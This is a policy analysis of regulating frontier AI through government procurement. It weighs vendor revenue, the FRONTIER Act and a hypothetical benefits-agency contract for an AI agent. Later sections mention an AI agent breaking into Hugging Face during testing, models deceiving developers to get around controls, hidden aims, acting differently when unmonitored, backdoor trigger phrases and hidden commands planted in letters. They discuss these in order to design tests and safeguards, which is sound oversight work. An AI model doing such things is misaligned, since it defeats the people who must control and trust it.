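A requirement can spread to the whole market without achieving its purpose. In its most likely scenario for Energy Star, Berkeley Lab assumed that only half of labeled computers would have their sleep feature switched on. LEED awards most of its points for a building's design, and Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the additional buildings used less energy. In the late 1990s, people who searched for security flaws found that government-evaluated operating systems withstood attacks no better than others.

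FIPS 140 has a better record because its laboratories examine the product itself and the vendor has to fix what they find. *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, published by NIST in 2011, reported that 61% of the modules brought in for testing had security flaws that vendors corrected before validation, even though they had considered the products ready to sell.

The EPA improved Energy Star by requiring manufacturers to ship computers with the power-saving features switched on, so customers no longer had to find the setting themselves.

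## Can contract terms do the work of law for frontier AI?

In 1993, computer makers redesigned their products for the US government, which bought perhaps a tenth of them. The government's share of frontier AI sales appears to be far smaller, so most vendors could probably do without its money, though they would find some of its other powers harder to ignore.

### What the government's money is worth

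In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million, as the procurement law specialist Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that year. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table shows the ceiling as a share of annualized revenue for each of those quarters.

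| Anthropic's revenue rate | All $200 million spent in one year | Spending spread over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 ($5.6 billion a year) | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 ($68 billion a year) | 0.3% | 0.15% |

At the later rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours.

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, because the government gets some of its access to Claude through other companies. For example, the military uses Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven system, and Anthropic may well count that as business revenue.

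Anthropic depends much more on business customers than on the Pentagon. PitchBook (2026) put its revenue at $47 billion a year around the middle of 2026, with 80% from enterprises. If those customers had cut their spending by 1%, Anthropic would have lost about $376 million a year, nearly twice the ceiling on its Pentagon contract. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) treated corporate doubts about the cost of AI as a threat to the company's revenue.

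GSA has even less money to withhold. Three products in its OneGov program cost less than fifty cents per agency, so if 400 agencies ordered one of them, the vendor would collect less than $200. Vendors presumably hope that cheap trials will lead to sales at full price. GSA can most easily drop a product before agencies depend on it, which is also when it pays the least.

States and cities buy on a small scale too. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed more than 600 state contracts in a 2023 dataset. The median value was about $1 million, which Anthropic now earns in about eight minutes.

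A vendor that cared only about money would give up federal sales rather than accept a term that cost it more than a fraction of a percent of its revenue.

### Other kinds of pressure

A vendor that loses the government as a customer may lose other customers too. Suppose a consulting firm uses one model on 50 projects, three of them for the Pentagon. If the Pentagon bars the model, the firm has to replace it on those three, but it may replace it on all 50 to avoid supporting two models. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk could have this effect even without Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

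The President's June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, adds to the pressure because agencies can terminate contracts over a subcontractor's conduct. *Harden It or Ship It?* (2026), by the law firm Ward & Berry, advises contractors to treat the memorandum's provisions on censorship, bias and surveillance as "live termination risks" and to examine the companies whose models they use.

Some of the government's apparent buying power comes from its power to regulate. After the Commerce Department's export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. The controls involved no contract, but a company negotiating one with the Pentagon knows that the same president oversees both departments.

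Reputation can work against the government. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted a deal, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. A boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store.

Competition between vendors is a more reliable source of bargaining power for the Pentagon. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A vendor that wants classified work therefore has to consider what its competitors will accept. The Pentagon has used this power to remove limits that vendors had set on its conduct, but it could also use it to demand better test results.

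The advantage disappears once the military depends on a particular model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Officials in that position can't credibly threaten to drop the product over a bad evaluation.

Exclusion is also too severe a penalty for ordinary faults. Vendors know that no sensible official will ban a company from federal work for reporting a weakened guardrail on the ninth day instead of the seventh.

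### A separate model for the government

A vendor may be able to satisfy the government without changing what everyone else gets. Anthropic already sold the Pentagon Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the public version. OpenAI says its Pentagon service runs only in the cloud, that the company controls the safety filters, and that staff with security clearances help oversee the service, a measure its ordinary customers don't need.

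How easily a vendor can separate the two versions depends on the requirement. If an agency wants politically neutral answers, the vendor can add a few sentences of instructions to the government's copy at almost no cost. Changing the model's behavior through further training costs more, but at least one vendor found it worthwhile to make a version for national security customers, Claude Gov.

No company would train a second frontier model from scratch for 0.3% of its revenue, so the public and government versions will normally come from the same original training. A contract term about that training, or about how the developer guards the model's weights, therefore affects everyone who uses the model. Such a term is more likely to reach private customers than one about the tone of the answers, for the same reason that sleep modes spread. It also costs the vendor more, so the vendor has more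 reason to refuse it.

The benefits office would need both kinds of term. Evidence that the developer tested the original model for deception is useful, but the office's own copy may have different instructions, filters and permissions.

### The case for regulation by contract

Many people in AI policy think governments should use their contracts more. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement a "core governance tool" because officials settle important questions about a system when they buy it, before most debates about regulation begin. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described governments in California using purchasing to push AI vendors to be more open. The law professor Cary Coglianese agreed in an interview with Federal News Network that contracts can secure transparency for the agency that signs them.

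Contracts are also fast. GSA took about seven months to get from a first draft to a mandatory clause, and it needed no vote in Congress because it already had the authority to set terms for its own purchases. (Palantir disputed how far that authority goes.)

A contract can also set rules for a particular use that a law for all frontier developers can't sensibly include. For example, the benefits office can limit how often a model may send a letter without a caseworker's approval, and it can set a stricter limit for letters that stop a payment than for letters that confirm an appointment.

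Tillipman nevertheless calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Sanchez-Graells, who had already used the term "regulation by contract" for British policy, calls that policy a "regulatory hallucination" because, like a chatbot's wrong answer, it is plausible and confident. Governments can use purchasing to pursue social goals, and according to Jotwell the UK has had some success with environmental protection, but the critics doubt that AI contracts will work as well. A paper at the Law and Technology Workshop found that contracts for AI often failed to address its particular risks because agencies had little bargaining power, knew less than the vendors and relied on generic templates. The paper's proposed remedies include joint purchasing and standard AI terms, and GSA's clause already provides such terms to some extent.

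### Four objections

Contracts usually get little public input. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days and published only parts of it. Altman later called the deal "rushed" and posted amendments on X, including a promise that the system would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Public anger, rather than a formal review, produced that change. Tillipman also points out a weakness in the word "intentionally." If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign smuggling ring, and it also builds profiles of every American the smugglers phoned, the Pentagon could say that nobody intended to watch those Americans.

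GSA's clause changed substantially after two rounds of public comment, which shows that purchasing terms don't have to be set in private. The objection is therefore much stronger against privately negotiated agreements than against standard clauses, but the most sensitive uses of AI tend to fall under private agreements.

*The next administration can reverse the terms.* That discourages developers from building costly testing programs around them. But terms that are easy to change have an advantage while evaluation methods are still poor, since a test written into a statute in 2026 might be useless by 2028. Congress can make a requirement harder to reverse by ordering agencies to include it in their contracts and letting them set the details, as it did for AI security at the Pentagon in Section 1513. Waiting for Congress to act gives up some of the speed that made contracts attractive.

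*People outside the contract get no rights from it.* If a model sends a claimant's medical file to a stranger, the vendor may have to notify and compensate the agency, but it has promised the claimant nothing. The gap is wider for harm that happens before a sale. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and a contract for a finished product would not have covered that. Defenders of contracts can correctly answer that outsiders still benefit when a vendor repairs a model they also use, or when a contract requires it to publish its test results. But a company harmed by a break-in would probably prefer the protection of a law.

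The last objection is *weak enforcement*. In the usual federal contract dispute, Tillipman writes, the contractor keeps working and seeks money later. Many military AI deals appear to be "other transactions", where disputes follow whatever procedure the parties negotiated. A decision on whether a use broke the terms may come months after the use. Technical controls can be faster, since a filter can block a forbidden request immediately. But in the January memo that demanded "any lawful use" terms, Hegseth also told the Pentagon to use models without usage constraints that might limit lawful military work. If OpenAI's filter blocks a lawful request, it is unclear whether the filter or the permission for any lawful use takes precedence.

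Tillipman's examples mostly concern limits on what the government may do. Contracts are particularly poor at enforcing these limits because the government interprets the law, acts on its interpretation and can end the contract if the vendor disagrees. Limits on the vendor are easier to enforce because the government can withhold payment, suspend the model or hire its own testers. Someone could therefore accept Tillipman's argument about surveillance and still want contracts to require evidence about a model's behavior.

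An agency that depends on the model may still prefer not to look for problems, which is a reason to have a second supplier. Regulators can have a similar conflict of interest. The Commerce Department promotes American AI, and the leading bill in Congress would also make it the main regulator.

### Whatever values the buyer holds

The federal rules on political neutrality show how easily an administration can write its politics into a purchasing requirement. GSA could trim those rules in its clause but not drop them, because the President's 2025 order still applies, as Will points out.

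The next president could use the same procurement rules to nearly the opposite effect, by ordering agencies to buy only models that correct stereotypes in the letters they edit. GSA could issue another deviation, and vendors could rewrite a few sentences in the instructions for their government copies.

Laws also reflect the values of the people who pass them, but a law telling every company what its chatbot may say about politics would need a majority in both chambers and would probably violate the First Amendment. The government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy, so an administration can use purchasing to pursue aims it could not impose by law. Judge Lin's finding that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic suggests that this freedom has some limit.

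A requirement that a model be "objective" is much easier to interpret politically than a requirement that it report its work honestly. Whether a model opened all 400 files it was given, for example, is a question of fact, and an official of either party would want an honest report.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23 with four cosponsors. It would impose duties on developers whether or not they sell to the government. Each tier in the table also includes the duties of the tiers above it.

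| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year |
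| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending within three years | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

Anthropic earned more than three times the highest revenue threshold in a single quarter.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The developer chooses and pays the verifier, which could encourage leniency. To counter this, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the license of a verifier whose verified models turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to put bad news in writing, a reason NASA's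 engineers did not always have with Starliner.

The bill sets no numerical limit on risk. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and each verifier proposes its own benchmarks. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this flexibility because technical standards fixed in law would go out of date. But the same flexibility means two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Still, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time, far more access than a contracting officer usually gets.

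According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A violation lasting a year could therefore cost $365 million, more than the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. GSA's clause, by contrast, caps the vendor's share of decommissioning costs at a quarter of the order's value.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. An action like the one against Anthropic's models in June would have had to follow this procedure if the government's reason was imminent catastrophic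 risk.

The bill would not replace the benefits office's contract. It defines "catastrophic" as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and ten wrong letters a day would never reach that level. The bill also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a critical safety incident, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a false count of claimants' files would not.

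The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so Congress could pass the whole bill and still leave the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons to contracts.

### State laws and the next Congress

Three state legislatures have already passed frontier AI safety bills. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 shortly before the House sponsors released their first draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

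That June draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, would ban retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's summary of the shorter FRONTIER Act mentions no such ban. The June draft would also override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's summary names all three states' laws as targets.

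But the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases. If it passed, a state that wanted more evidence about catastrophic risk than federal law required could no longer demand it from every developer, only from those that wanted to sell to it. Purchasing terms would then matter more to states.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. After the Hugging Face break-in, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, Kelley reported in August. By mid-September, no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Other members had competing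 bills, including one for an Energy Department testing program and another requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, as Smith notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before then, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The President could veto any new version, and in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) expects that possibility to favor a light-touch law. Even if the President signed the bill in January, large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their first plans under it.

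## What would a contract that required evidence of alignment say?

Until Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, an agency that wants evidence about a model's behavior has to ask for it in the contract. Suppose a benefits agency handles 200,000 cases a month and wants to buy an AI agent that reads claimants' letters and changes their case records itself. The agency, its contract and its figures are imaginary.

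The agency could borrow some of the wording from Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, which lists model clauses from the EU, the Australian government, the GovAI Coalition (a group of US state and local governments) and others.

### Permitted actions and hazards

The contract starts with a list of what the agent may do: file documents, update contact details, book appointments, and start, change or stop a payment. For each action, the list names a document that must be in the file first. For example, the agent may replace a claimant's bank account number only if the claimant has sent in a signed form. An action is unauthorized if it isn't on the list or if its document is missing. A program can check most of this without anyone working out what the agent intended.

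*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which advises organizations outside the EU, recommends that contracts define a system's permitted use. Such a definition can restrain the buyer too. Commenting on GSA's March draft, the advocacy group ARI (2026) warned that an agency could use AI to profile benefit applicants from the tone of their letters and single out those most likely to abandon an appeal, and that this would probably be legal. The imaginary contract therefore bars the agent from recording any judgment of a claimant's personality. Managers who later wanted such profiles would have to amend the contract, which would leave a record.

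The contract next lists hazards. The agent might read a letter about a claimant's dead brother and close the claimant's own case. A thief might send a letter with a hidden command to change a bank account. The agent might also decide, as Claude Mythos 5 did in a test, that the people it is dealing with are fake. For each hazard, the agency and the vendor agree on a safeguard that works even when the agent's judgment fails. A five-day delay on every new bank account, with a text message to the claimant's old phone number, would give the claimant time to stop the thief. The EU's clauses already require suppliers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

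### Two failures a month

The contract allows an unauthorized change in at most 1 case in 100,000. If the agent just meets this limit, the agency should expect two such cases a month. The limit is above zero because no test can prove a rate of zero, and because the agency's caseworkers make mistakes too. If they make an unauthorized change in 1 case in 5,000, the agency already has 40 a month.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that vendors will resist terms on unwanted actions by AI agents because such actions are so unpredictable. A vendor that refuses to guarantee a maximum rate of unwanted actions might still agree to a test that the agent must pass before the government pays, because the vendor would know the result before it had much to lose. The EU's clauses include a blank for such thresholds.

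### Evidence before the award

Before the agency chooses a vendor, each bidder must identify the exact version and settings it is offering. It must also report how many cases it tested, where they came from, how many unauthorized changes the agent made, and how many earlier versions failed. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* proposes something similar, noting that an agency can receive hundreds of pages from a vendor without learning which model produced the results or whether the tests resembled the agency's own work.

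Vendors often leave out performance results when they can. The GovAI Coalition has a standard FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and found that 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no numbers. One vendor that did give a number wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which doesn't describe the test. The coalition's own review mainly checked whether the answers were complete, not whether they were accurate.

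These vendors had reasons to be brief. The FactSheets are voluntary and many are public, so competitors can read them. Vendors might disclose more in a confidential bid, especially if the agency rejected any bid that left out the results.

### A test the vendor does not run

An independent tester then runs the agent on a copy of the agency's database, using closed cases with the names changed. By the formula for clean trials, the tester needs about 300,000 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the contract allows one failure, the tester needs about 474,000 cases. The agency closes enough cases in six weeks for the shorter test.

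The longer test is fairer to a good vendor, as the chances of passing show.

| Agent's true failure rate | 300,000 cases, no failures allowed | 474,000 cases, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 37% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% | 92% |

An agent ten times better than the contract requires would fail the shorter test about a quarter of the time. The government and the vendor have to choose the test in advance. If the vendor could start with the shorter test and extend it after one failure, an agent exactly at the limit would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

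Old cases contain few attacks, so the testers also get 500 hours to write letters with hidden commands. The agent fails if any letter causes an unauthorized change that the safeguards don't stop.

GSA's clause already lets the government run its own tests, and according to Zava, the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a requirement closer to a pass mark. Congress would fund AI agents for government work only if they were law-following, and the government would have to prove this by a specified evaluation before using them. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that research centers assess hacking ability. Those centers could also run a test like the benefits agency's.

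### The official and the next version

Under the hypothetical contract, a named official signs a statement that this version of the system, with these permissions, may make about two unauthorized changes a month. Federal rules for high-impact AI already require a signature from whoever accepts the risk. They also require a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and the official must see that reviewer's comments. The contract adds the expected number of failures, so the official knows what risk they are accepting.

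The same official can stop the agent. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, proposes that every contract name the office that may pause a system, order a correction or a new approval, or end its use. The agency should choose someone who is not responsible for clearing the agency's backlog.

The approval lapses when the model changes, and the new version has to pass the same test. GSA's clause is meant to give buyers 30 days with access to both models. If the agency spent those days running the new version on a copy of each day's cases, it would get 200,000 trials. Even with no failures, it could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 67,000, so it would have to add 100,000 old cases.

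Developers sometimes give more time. Zava notes that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models 61 days later. About 400,000 cases would reach the agency in that time, more than enough for the shorter test if the replacement were available from the first day. When a developer retires a model that a reseller has sold, GSA's clause requires the reseller to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the replacement. The imaginary contract also requires the agent to stop and caseworkers to take over if the new version hasn't passed by the time the old one is retired.

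### Watching the agent at work

Checking a random sample of cases would hardly ever reveal a failure this rare. If the agent makes two unauthorized changes in a month and the agency checks 1% of cases, the check has about a 2% chance of finding at least one. The contract therefore requires a separate program to compare every change in the database with the list of permitted actions and the documents in the file. The agent has no access to this program or its records.

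Under GSA's clause, the vendor must summarize an agent's intermediate actions, as far as the system records them. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which is a good reason for the agency to rely on the database's own records.

The agency's use of the agent stops automatically after six unauthorized changes in a month. An agent making such changes at exactly the highest rate the contract allows would reach six by chance in about one month in 60, while an agent at five times that rate would reach six in 93% of months. An agent at only twice the allowed rate would reach six in about one month in five, so the agency should also track the yearly total.

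The vendor must report any unauthorized change within 24 hours of discovering it. GSA's 72-hour deadline covers only "material" violations, but the imaginary contract already defines an unauthorized change, so the parties have less to argue about.

The contract also lets the agency suspend the agent at any time, as GSA's clause does, according to Will. But 200,000 cases would still arrive every month. At 15 minutes each, they would take more than 300 caseworkers to handle, and an agency that has let those people go can't in practice use its right to suspend. The contract therefore requires a fallback, either a second approved model or enough trained staff for urgent cases.

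When the contract ends, the vendor returns the records in a format another system can read. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, federal guidance tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to make sure the parts needed to run and monitor a system remain available as long as necessary. Under GSA's clause, the vendor must also delete government data and any copies of the model it trained on that data, and document the deletion.

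### If a caseworker approves the risky changes

Suppose 10,000 of the monthly cases involve a payment or a bank account, and a caseworker has to approve each change. If caseworkers catch nine out of ten unauthorized changes, the agent can attempt one in every 10,000 of these cases and still stay within the limit of 1 in 100,000. Showing that the agent meets this looser limit takes about 30,000 trials without an unauthorized attempt, instead of 300,000.

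The agency also has to test the caseworkers. If testers slip 29 unauthorized changes into the queue and the caseworkers catch all of them, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the caseworkers miss no more than one in ten. But this claim and the one based on the clean trials each have a 5% chance of error, so the agency can be only 90% confident that both are true. To be 95% confident of both, it needs about 36,900 clean trials and 36 planted changes.

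At three minutes each, the approvals would take 500 hours a month, which is full-time work for three to four caseworkers. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) gives a suitable example clause, which requires that a person can override any recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. If the log also recorded times, it would show whether someone had approved 200 changes in ten minutes.

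The calculation assumes that the caseworker and the agent make unrelated mistakes. A convincing forged form may fool both, so the delay on new bank accounts is still necessary.

Approval doesn't cover the other 190,000 cases. For those, the agency can run the full test, or accept a rate of 1 unauthorized change in 10,000 cases where the change is easy to reverse, such as a wrong appointment time. That rate would mean about 19 unauthorized changes a month.

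### If the test costs too much

If each trial costs a dollar in computing and checking, the shorter test costs $300,000, and four retests a year would cost $1.2 million. Many agencies also lack the staff to evaluate AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agency has several cheaper choices.

The agency can remove the agent's access to the records. The agent then drafts each change, and a caseworker reads the file and enters the change. The agency saves less labor but no longer needs to show that the agent will never act without permission.

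The agency can run a small pilot. Federal rules exempt pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices for high-impact AI if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still follow those practices where practicable. At 10,000 cases a month, with a person checking every change, a pilot would take 30 months to collect 300,000 trials. It would reveal common failures long before then, but it couldn't prove the failure rate in a reasonable time.

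Ten agencies could share one test for $30,000 each, plus the cost of trying the agent on their own forms. The testing guidelines that NIST and GSA are developing could make sharing easier. The Federation of American Scientists warns that joint purchasing can lock many governments into the same terms, so a mistake in the shared test would affect all of them.

Finally, the agency can pay for 30,000 trials and accept weaker evidence. A clean result would leave open the possibility of up to 20 unauthorized changes a month instead of two, and the official might reasonably refuse to sign for that many.

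### Complying on paper

A vendor or an agency could meet each term by producing the right documents without making the agent any safer. The agency can find most of these cases by running a test instead of asking for another document.

| Term | Compliance on paper only | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The contract has a list, but the agent's account can edit everything | A tester attempts a forbidden change with the agent's login |
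| Hazards | The vendor copies another customer's list | A tester creates each hazard in the copy of the database |
| Tolerated rate | The vendor counts only the changes that claimants complain about | Planted unauthorized changes are missing from the count |
| Evidence before award | The bid gives a score but no test cases | The agency asks for the cases and reruns 1,000 of them |
| Independent test | The tester repeats a few easy cases, or uses a specially prepared version | The agency counts the distinct cases and compares the version with the one in use |
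| Named official | The official signs without reading the results | Someone asks the official how many failures to expect each month |
| Retesting | The vendor describes a new model as a minor update | The agency runs the same 1,000 cases every week and sees a sudden change |
| Monitoring | The system keeps logs that nobody reads | Nobody reacts to a planted change |
| Incident notice | The vendor delays "discovering" the problem | The vendor's internal messages are older than its notice |
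| Suspension and exit | The agency has the right to stop but no fallback | The agency turns the agent off for a day, and about 9,500 cases pile up |

The agency itself would be responsible for several of these failures. A program manager who needs the agent may not want to turn it off for a day, so the official who accepted the risk should schedule the exercise.

### Promises that nobody can check

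The agency might also want the vendor to promise that the model has no hidden aims. Nobody yet knows how to verify this. A model with no hidden aims and a model waiting for a better opportunity to act on them could both process 300,000 cases without a mistake. The promise could even lead the agency to choose a careless vendor that signed immediately over a careful one that refused.

The agency can instead ask the vendor to list every test for deception it has run on the model, including those the model failed, and to state that it knows of no other evidence of hidden aims. An investigator could later compare that statement with the company's records. A federal agency would first have to check whether purchasing law lets it demand such a statement. Because a disclosure requirement could reward a vendor for not looking, the contract should specify some of the tests. In one, outsiders would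 train a hidden aim into a copy of the model and see whether the vendor's auditors could find it. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, since an aim that developed by accident might be harder to find than a planted one.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can know that a law-following agent will behave as well when nobody is watching. Testers could run 10,000 pairs of cases, identical except that one in each pair shows signs of monitoring, and compare the results. This comparison would fail if the model recognized both cases as tests. Having the monitoring program check every change helps more, because the agent then never works unwatched.

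Their other question is about backdoors, such as a secret phrase that turns off an agent's limits. Testing cannot rule these out. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>16</sup> four-word phrases, and checking a million of them every second would take more than 300 years. The agency can ask who had access to the training data and the model's weights, and request a record of every change to them. It can also make sure the safeguards on bank accounts don't depend on what the model reads.

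A promise to obey the law is easier to test. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines law-following AI partly by its refusal to follow illegal orders or to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. Testers can give the agent both kinds of order in the copy of the database and count the refusals, though the result applies only to the orders they thought to test.

The agency also can't verify that the reasons an agent gives are its real ones. If the agent closes a case and says the claimant has died, the agency should look for a death certificate, which is useful evidence whatever led the agent to act.

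Limits on access work even if all the vendor's assurances are wrong. Suppose the database accepts at most 50 new bank accounts a day from the agent, and the average monthly payment is $1,500. An agent with a hidden aim could then divert at most $75,000 a month with one day's changes, and the five-day delay would give claimants and the monitoring program time to stop the changes.
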